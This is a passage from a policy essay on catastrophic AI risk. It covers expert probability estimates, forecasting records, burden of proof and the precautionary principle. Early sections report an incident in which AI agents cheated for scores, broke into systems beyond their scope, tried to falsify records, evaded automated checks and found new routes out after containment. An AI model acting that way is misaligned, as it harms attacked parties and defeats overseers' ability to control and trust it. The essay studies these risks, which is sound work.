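Christiano sees the incident as a warning about much larger ones. In his view, developers train models to achieve high scores, the models increasingly cheat to get them, and penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. According to the summary that accompanies his lectures, the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same arc as an attempted AI takeover, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Christiano puts the risk of a takeover next year at about 10%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last.

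The comparison holds for much of what happened. The agents pooled their discoveries, gained access to more and more systems, tried to falsify records and continued after recognising that they were out of bounds. But the missing elements make a large difference. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about evading automated checks, but only rarely and weakly about evading people. When Hugging Face locked the agents out, one of those remaining guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. An AI system trying to escape human control would presumably have treated the loss of access as a countermeasure.

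Others read the incident as a security failure. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. On this reading, the remedies are familiar: separating the agents, limiting what each can reach, and stopping a test when an alarm goes off. OpenAI writes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", though it thinks they call for stricter defences. According to Antena 3, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that AI could make cyberattacks worse but sees no credible scenario for human extinction in the near term.

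The security reading explains July well, because people had several chances to stop the agents by ordinary means. It is weaker on what happened after they used one. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI's staff rebuilt the server and blocked the routes they knew about, but within about a day of the restart the agents found another way to the internet through a previously unknown flaw. Better security would probably have contained these agents. Whether it could contain agents that are much better at finding flaws depends on whether defenders improve as quickly.

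### From these agents to stronger ones

Some of the reassuring evidence may depend on the limits of current models. The investigators could reconstruct the attack because the agents wrote openly about their plans, planned only a step or two ahead when evading security, and faked their records clumsily. A stronger system might do none of these things. Christiano expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will depend on AI to review other AI, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*. He also says nobody has yet shown that chain-of-thought monitoring, or using weaker models to oversee stronger ones, can control advanced systems.

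Today's failures might not carry over to later systems either. Developers can stop rewarding the kinds of cheating they find, and can train agents to report when a task is impossible. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expects better grading and fewer loopholes to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping people in control of superintelligence.

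Greater intelligence alone is unlikely to solve the problem. The agents in July mostly understood that the attack was out of scope but carried on, so a better understanding of the rules wouldn't necessarily have changed what they did. Developers would have to change how much weight a model gives to the rules when following them would prevent a high score.

One way to measure progress is to give each new model the same kind of impossible tasks under the same safeguards, and let outsiders count how often agents cross a boundary and how often they tell a person. Fewer violations and more reports would be encouraging as long as overseers could still read the agents' reasoning and trust the record of their actions. If violations became rarer while the reasoning became harder to read, overseers couldn't tell whether the agents were behaving better or hiding more.

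## How far do experts disagree, and what are their probabilities worth?

Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover next year at 10%. The many other such figures in public debate range from practically zero to near certainty. A government that wants to rely on expert opinion has to know what each figure refers to and what supports it.

### Who gave which number

AI Impacts, a research group, runs one of the largest surveys of AI researchers. It collected answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts invited almost 20,000 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment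 of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18%, because a minority gave much higher figures. A quarter gave at least 25%.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that answers in the 2023 round ranged from 0% to 100%. When 241 language models were asked the same question for that paper, their median answer was also 10%. The models probably learned the figure from published polls, so their answer is not independent confirmation. People who have read the same polls may also be repeating one another.

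The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record on general questions). In spring 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047. Because the experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%.

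Of 25 leading researchers interviewed in August and September 2025, 20 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI would get better at programming, then mathematics and eventually AI development, but disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. This may be because the company researchers know more about the newest systems, or because people who expect a transformation are more likely to join such companies.

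Some individuals give much higher figures than the surveys. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate the chance, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or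 just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. People who give a probability in public are also not a random sample. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Irving gave his estimate in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented.

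### Why one 10% is not the same as another

Several of these people say 10%, but they are often answering different questions:

| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit | 10% |
| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | By 2100 | 25% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | 0.01% |
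| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | By 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | By 2100 | 12% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | Next ten years | Over 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Next year | About 10% |

The period a probability covers makes a large difference. A constant risk of 10% per decade would add up to about 54% by 2100, while a constant 10% per year would reach 65% within ten years. Real risks would change over time, but the calculation shows how little the surveyed researchers agree with Hubinger or Christiano even when they name the same figure. News reports can misstate the period. A summary accompanying the Los Angeles Times article changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade", which would leave only three or four years.

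Estimates also differ in which event they cover. Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems being in control and people no longer being able to stop them. He thinks many people would probably die, but his definition does not require it. The question in the 2023 survey covered disempowerment as well as extinction, but headlines announced a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts.

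Small changes in wording can shift dates by decades. The researchers in the December 2024 survey gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they gave 2098 when asked when machines could take over every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. Many respondents may have had no settled forecast and worked one out from the question they were asked.

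People who ignore a survey could also hold different views from those who answer. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano considered the possibility that worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as others. If that were true of the latest round, only about 26% of the researchers invited would give at least 10%, compared with 51% of those who answered. AI Impacts found similar response rates among most groups it could compare in the 2023 round, but it could not compare the opinions of people who never answered. The latest survey probably also includes too few researchers from frontier companies, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences AI Impacts used to compile its list.

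### Why argument does not close the gap

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether sceptics and worried experts disagree simply because they have never examined each other's reasons. It published the results in 2024 in Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven worried experts spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and debating online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried expert 31.

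During the debate, the sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate itself. Three of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

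The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried expert, on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

An example from Rosenberg and colleagues helps explain why such questions settle so little. A sceptic thinks the overall risk is 1% and sees a 20% chance that some warning sign will appear. If it appears, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.4%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.4%. Even the higher figure is far below 25%. If one question were likely to resolve the dispute, the two sides would already disagree less.

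Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics' median was 90% and the worried group's 88%. They disagreed about four other things:

* how soon AI would be far beyond people in every relevant field
* how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction
* how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone
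* how well society would respond to the danger

Much of the dispute is about speed. The worried group's median date for AI displacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

The two groups also started from different assumptions. Sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so rapid extinction is unlikely, while worried experts reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones extinct. The worried experts also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The Hugging Face break-in is a partial demonstration, and asking the same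 22 people again would show whether it changed their views.

The study was small and chose participants because they disagreed, so it cannot show how common each view is. It also defined an existential catastrophe strictly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and the economy working would not count. In a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, estimated that extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

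Forecasters sometimes disagree less when they consider a specific scenario. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that six years' worth of AI progress would soon happen in two. Superforecasters gave 8%, but their estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Part of the disagreement is about whether AI will reach that level, which people will be able to observe.

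### What could justify a number?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, argue in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from a large set of similar past cases. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from asteroid counts and a theory of how asteroids move. There are no past cases of AI causing human extinction, and no comparable theory to calculate its chance from. That leaves personal judgement, which deserves trust if the person has been right about similar questions before, but no one has a track record on events of this kind.

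A forecaster could have an excellent record on ordinary questions and still be wildly wrong about catastrophes, because the usual scoring methods hardly penalise errors about rare events. The Brier score squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%. If the disaster does not happen, the first forecaster's penalty is 0.0001 and the second's is practically zero. For an ordinary event that does happen, forecasting 60% instead of 61% increases the penalty by nearly 80 times the difference between those two.

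Christiano accepts much of this. He says there is no quantitative model or reference class for an AI takeover, and that any number is somebody's subjective opinion. He thinks a takeover would be roughly 50% likely if developers built AI as fast and as easily as possible. He hopes the real risk is lower, because he does not expect them to take that route, but he still wants immediate action. These positions are consistent, since someone can be unsure whether a risk is 10% or 50% and still be confident that it is too high.

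Bayesians reply that anyone who has to act is implicitly using a probability, and that applies here too. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk and cost 0.01% of what the disaster would destroy. Judged by average losses, the measure is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%. A government that rejects it by that test is acting as though the risk were lower, and stating its estimate would let others challenge it.

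Decisions do involve judgements about likelihood, as this reply says, but they rarely require an exact probability. The measure above would be worth its cost at either the sceptics' 0.12% or the worried experts' 20%. If it cost ten times as much, it would be worth adopting only if the probability were at least 1%, and the two groups would disagree about whether to adopt it. Some of the sceptics in the 2023 study considered even 1% a high risk, and one wanted the same policy response to a 1% chance of most people dying as to a 25% chance.

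Estimates of risk do not determine policy by themselves. In the December 2024 survey, 34% of researchers were most optimistic about a faster global pace of AI development over the next five years, 29% about the current pace and 34% about a slower one. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted, but the two surveys had different respondents and answer options.

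### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation may put the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but the calculation could contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discussed fears that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. The overall risk has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

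Suppose the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 10% if it were. The total is then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. That is a thousand times the figure in the argument, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total, whereas having independent experts look for errors could.

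A sceptic who puts the risk from AI at 0.12% could adjust that estimate for the chance of being wrong. If there were a 5% chance that the sceptic's argument was flawed, and the risk would be 20% in that case, the overall estimate would rise to about 1.1%. But a careful sceptic may have already allowed for error, in which case this adjustment would count it twice.

The same reasoning weakens confident predictions of doom. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superhuman AI with present methods would kill everyone. Suppose an argument of this kind implies a 99% chance of extinction, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 5%. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 80%. The chance of survival rises from 1% to about 20%, although 80% is still an extraordinary risk. An argument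 with many uncertain steps is more likely to contain a mistake, so the chance of a flaw could be much higher than 20%.

The answer depends heavily on how large the risk would be if the argument failed. In the one-in-a-million example, lowering that risk from 10% to 0.01% would reduce the total to about two in a million. For AI, people dispute the size of that risk as much as they dispute the arguments. The calculation is therefore a good reason to distrust extreme confidence in either direction, but it cannot produce a reliable estimate from unreliable inputs.

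### How past forecasts have fared

Some famous forecasts greatly overestimated the pace of AI progress. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train and employ radiologists.

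Recent forecasts have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the length of the longest software tasks that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already close to both medians.

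There was a larger surprise in mathematics. In 2025 the institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them gave about 30% or less, and another quarter gave 81% or more. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of these problems, came 14 years before 2040, though he and Claude share the credit.

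Forecasts of when machines will outperform people at every task have moved closer too. The median date in the AI Impacts surveys was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. A good forecast should be about as likely to move later as earlier, so repeated shifts in one direction suggest that researchers were slow to react to progress. But *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an older survey, had already found even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050, so some of the apparent trend may come from differences in samples and definitions.

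Forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities have not necessarily underestimated its danger. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term progress but disagreed about extinction, so the accuracy of their short-term forecasts would not show who was right about extinction. But the recent misses suggest that people may have less time to prepare than the median dates imply.

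### Ranges instead of single figures

A single probability can hide how much evidence supports it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The three unseen sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the probability of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Someone who has to name one figure might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that figure doesn't show that half the die is unknown.

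Lohn calls the lower figure belief, the strength of the evidence for an outcome. The upper figure is plausibility, what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. He proposes asking experts for three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it will not, and their ignorance. Two experts who both say 25% could mean very different things:

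| Certain it will happen | Certain it will not | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% |

In both rows, a quarter of the evidence points to a catastrophe, but the first expert claims to know the odds and the second admits to knowing almost nothing. An analyst can also allow for an expert's limited reliability. If the analyst considers an expert 30% reliable, the expert's numbers change from 0.2, 0.8 and 0 to 0.06, 0.24 and 0.7, and the single figure of 20% becomes a range from 6% to 76%.

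Ranges also have weaknesses. Someone still has to choose the endpoints, which may be as subjective as choosing a single probability. When experts contradict one another, the result depends on the rule for combining their answers, and Lohn warns that belief and plausibility may then no longer be lower and upper limits on a probability. A range can also be too wide to give much guidance, as 0.1% to 99.7% is, even if it accurately reflects how little is known.

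For policy, it is most useful to compare the range of expert estimates with the probability at which a measure becomes worthwhile. If the whole range is above that threshold, governments can adopt the measure without agreeing on a number. If the range includes values on both sides, they can look for evidence that would narrow it or use a decision rule that does not need probabilities. Lohn suggests that policymakers who ask for a probability also ask how strong the evidence is that the disaster will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

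## Who should bear the burden of proof when nobody knows?

If expert estimates fall on both sides of the point where a measure becomes worthwhile, a government can't use them to decide whether to adopt it. The outcome then depends on the burden of proof, the rule for who loses when neither side can prove its case. Not knowing whether people could control superintelligence is a reason to stop developing it if developers have to prove it safe, but a reason to continue if regulators have to prove it dangerous.

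| What the evidence shows | If developers must prove safety | If regulators must prove danger |
|---|---|---|
| The system is safe | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| The system is dangerous | Stop | Stop |
| Neither | Stop | Go ahead |

The two rules give different results only in the last row, which describes superintelligence today. Neither rule specifies how strong the proof has to be. A developer might have to show that a system is probably safe, or that the chance of disaster is below one in a million. Few projects that pass the first test would pass the second.

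### Putting the burden on developers

The best-known demand of this kind is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. At its launch in October 2025, its supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 71,000 people have signed.

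Stuart Russell, another signatory, says the prohibition is only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). In practice the difference is small for now, because a duty to prove safety works as a ban until somebody learns how to prove it. *Taking control* (2023), which also puts the burden on developers, acknowledges that experts do not know how to show that a dangerous system is safe.

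One argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they have the evidence. In a dispute over French nuclear tests, Judge Christopher Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice reasoned that the party causing a threat may hold most of the information about it, and so should have to prove that its actions are harmless. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies his reasoning to AI companies. Developers may not understand the information they hold. OpenAI's incident leaders didn't know about their agents' message board in early July, though outsiders knew even less.

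Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put this position into treaty language in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on their book's website. States would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations to a new international agency beforehand, and could normally start if the agency did not reply within 30 days. Smaller runs would need no approval. Under the treaty, anyone who broke the limits without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent.

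In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues defend a similar plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, so they set the limit low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the plan would permit.

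A fixed limit would also weaken over time, because better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, the computation needed falls a hundredfold in about 4.2 years. A run too small to need approval could then match the largest one permitted today. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better methods too, although they call this "normally a bad idea".

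They suggest lifting the halt once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years and agree on methods that work, among other conditions. But researchers would have to build that record on systems weaker than the ones the halt forbids, and success with those might not carry over to stronger ones. The halt could last for decades, or never end, if no evidence gathered under it could be enough.

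### Putting the burden on regulators

That possibility is a strong reason to put the burden on the other side. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) argues that nobody can prove or disprove that superintelligence will exist, and that policies aimed only at this speculative danger are likely to have high costs and few benefits. He expects a licence for training advanced systems to hurt small companies and open-source developers most, because large companies can more easily afford to comply. He also worries that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from privacy, discrimination and jobs. Some of his technical doubts look weaker now, including the suggestion that progress might soon need new breakthroughs, but his points about policy don't depend on them.

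Several politicians and investors take a similar position. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and said that rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science". It also quotes the investor Martin Casado, who wants to keep existing rules until people understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of ordinary computer systems.

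Delay could also lead to deaths if AI would have produced cures sooner, and a country that restrained its own companies might fall behind. Scher and colleagues, who favour a worldwide halt, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the burden of proof binds only the more careful developers, less careful ones could end up deciding whether to build such AI.

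Waiting for proof of harm works well for many products. If a kitchen appliance starts fires, the manufacturer can recall it after the first few. This approach fails when the first clear evidence is the disaster itself. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before the launch that destroyed it. Those nine flights proved little about its safety, because even if each flight had a 28% chance of disaster, nine in a row would be safe about 5% of the time (0.72^9 ≈ 0.05).

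### Raising the burden with the stakes

A third position is that the required proof should depend on how much damage a mistake could do. Suppose that refusing a safe system forgoes a benefit B, that approving a dangerous one causes a loss L, and that the probability of danger is p. Approval is better on average if

(1 − p) × B > p × L, which means that p < B / (B + L).

If approving a dangerous system and rejecting a safe one are equally harmful, a regulator should approve any system that is more likely safe than dangerous. If a wrong approval does 99 times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the regulator should approve a system only if the probability that it is dangerous is below 1%. If it does 9,999 times as much harm, that probability has to be below 0.01%.

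Regulators of medicines, aircraft and reactors use versions of this approach. *Affirmative safety* (2024) notes that in high-risk industries with well-developed risk management, developers must show that risk is below an acceptable level, and it proposes the same for advanced AI. Developers often do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Six British industries use safety cases, according to *Safety Cases* (2024).

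The comparison supports the principle better than it supports the method. Medicines are tested on a small group of volunteers first, so a mistake harms few people and researchers can learn from it. After an aeroplane crash, investigators can examine the wreckage and engineers can change the next design. But losing control of an AI would by definition be hard or impossible to reverse. An AI model might also behave differently because it recognises a test, which a medicine can't do. And reactor engineers can rely on physics that they understand far better than anyone understands a frontier model.

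Approval before sale protects patients because a medicine in a warehouse does no harm, but an AI system can do harm while its developer is still testing it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model that OpenAI had never released, so requiring a licence to sell the model would have come too late to stop them.

Testing alone also can't show that a system meets the strictest standards. Even 30,000 trials without a failure would show only that something probably fails less than once in 10,000 uses, and nobody can run even one realistic trial in which a superintelligence has the chance to take over. Developers would have to rely on argument, but Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a convincing safety case may no longer show that anyone understands the system. People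 write safety cases under time pressure, increasingly with AI that can produce a coherent document no human has thought through. The researchers propose that whoever approves a system should have to explain its safety argument, challenge it and state what they don't understand.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which lack of proof is no reason to delay protection against grave harm. The weak form goes no further than that. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, governments agreed that scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The weak form rebuts the argument that nothing should be done about AI until the danger is certain, but it doesn't settle which measure to choose or how much to pay for it.

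The strong form of the precautionary principle treats uncertainty as a reason to act. The World Charter for Nature (1982) holds that activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand their potential harmful effects. Applied to superintelligence, this puts the burden of proof on developers. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* describes both the strong and weak forms in international law. It points out that the weak form doesn't oblige a state to restrict AI, but can help a state that does so defend itself against claims under economic law.

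The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form forbids every course of action. Restrictions carry risks too, so if uncertainty about harm is enough to rule something out, it also rules out restrictions. Scher and colleagues concede several such risks in their own plan. Governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, and the United States would give up its lead. Patients might also die who would have received a cure without a halt. Supporters of the strong form who count only the risks of building AI are assuming that the risks of restricting it don't matter.

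### When is it reasonable to plan for the worst?

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that precaution makes sense if people apply it only under certain conditions. He started from maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose that superintelligence under human control would be worth 100, loss of control would cost 1,000, and waiting is worth 20 whatever happens:

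| Choice | If people keep control | If people lose control | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Wait | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Maximin says to wait. Judged by averages, building is better if the probability of losing control is below 80/1,100, or about 7%, and the experts' estimates lie on both sides of that. But maximin would still say to wait if the chance of disaster were one in a billion and success were worth a million. Gardiner avoids such results by adopting three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and adding a fourth:

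* The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
* They care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious choice guarantees.
* The other choices have outcomes they cannot accept.
* The outcomes they consider are realistic.

AI meets the first condition fairly well, since there are no past cases, no accepted model and no forecaster with a relevant record. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes this reason for pessimism from the view that bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when people know the odds. Only the first reason weakens as evidence improves. Advocates of a halt who are as sure of extinction as Yudkowsky and Soares need neither reason, because they can reject superintelligence on ordinary cost-benefit grounds.

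The second condition is the weakest for AI. It would hold if life without superintelligence were good enough that people had little reason to want more. But a patient with an incurable disease or a family in extreme poverty could gain enormously from it. Supporters of the Statement answer that specialised AI tools could provide most of the benefits, and Scher and colleagues would allow existing models and exempt safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars. The supporters may be right, but nobody has shown how far such tools could advance medicine or science.

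The condition also assumes that caution guarantees a minimum. If a less careful rival might build superintelligence during a halt, the worst outcome of waiting is also −1,000, and maximin no longer favours waiting. The case for a halt then depends on how well countries can enforce it. Small precautions satisfy the condition more easily than a ban lasting decades. A developer that spends an extra month on tests gives up little even if the tests prove unnecessary.

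Human extinction meets the third condition, but restrictions may have unacceptable outcomes too, such as a war over enforcement or a government that uses its new surveillance powers to stay in office forever. The draft treaty compares the danger of a single superintelligence built by an outsider to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange, which suggests how far some states might go to stop one. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive most other AI catastrophes, but not a takeover. On that view, Gardiner's rule would still favour a halt, provided it made a takeover less likely without creating a comparable danger.

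The fourth condition keeps out far-fetched disasters. Without it, as the philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002, someone could object to any precaution by saying that it might itself somehow cause a catastrophe. Jeroen Hopster, who studies precaution under climate uncertainty, finds that scholars of the principle all seem to agree on this requirement. Whether the risk of AI escaping control meets it is disputed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found only weak plausibility for most parts of the argument that AI could escape control. It did not dismiss the risk, but concluded that governments need better evidence.

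The Hugging Face incident makes some parts more realistic, although the agents showed no ambition to take over. The first condition is also in some tension with the fourth, because to call a danger realistic, people need at least a rough idea of how likely it is, which they lack under the first condition. But they could know enough to reject a probability of one in a billion and still not enough to choose between 1% and 20%. Many AI researchers seem to be in roughly that position.

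Some philosophers doubt that any single rule can settle this question. *There is no core to precaution* compares Gardiner's principle with precautions in navigation, which are so varied that nobody can rank them from weak to strong. On this view, a government should look for a set of habits that suit the danger rather than a single formula.

### Waiting for evidence

A burden of proof has to specify when the proof is due. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A government could have limited the number of AI chips fairly cheaply when there were few of them. Scher and colleagues expect every year of delay to make the chips harder to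 find and track.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a related problem the evidence dilemma. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments that act early may get stuck with measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge was mainly concerned that changing course gets harder over time. AI also changes while researchers study it, so by the time they have understood one model, companies may be using a much more capable one.

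Supporters of evidence-based policy would reserve strict rules for risks that researchers have established. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, and 16 colleagues argued in 2024 that governments should have strong evidence before adopting policies that commit them heavily. They have good reasons, since a rule based on a mistaken theory can waste money, miss the real danger and be hard to repeal. Bommasani and colleagues still want governments to act, and have since urged them to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about safety, track harms afterwards and protect outside researchers from legal action.

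Casper and colleagues warn that a demand for evidence can become an excuse for delay. They print a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter opposing the California AI bill side by side, and challenge readers to tell which is which. The resemblance is a good reason to be wary of such rhetoric, but it doesn't show that the bill's opponents were wrong. By 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, while nobody has comparable evidence that AI will escape control.

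Their point about incentives is stronger. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents could be used against the companies in court. If regulators can act only on proof of harm, and companies hold most of the evidence, a company benefits from not looking for harm. Voluntary disclosure has a similar weakness. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, although other developers could have learned from it.

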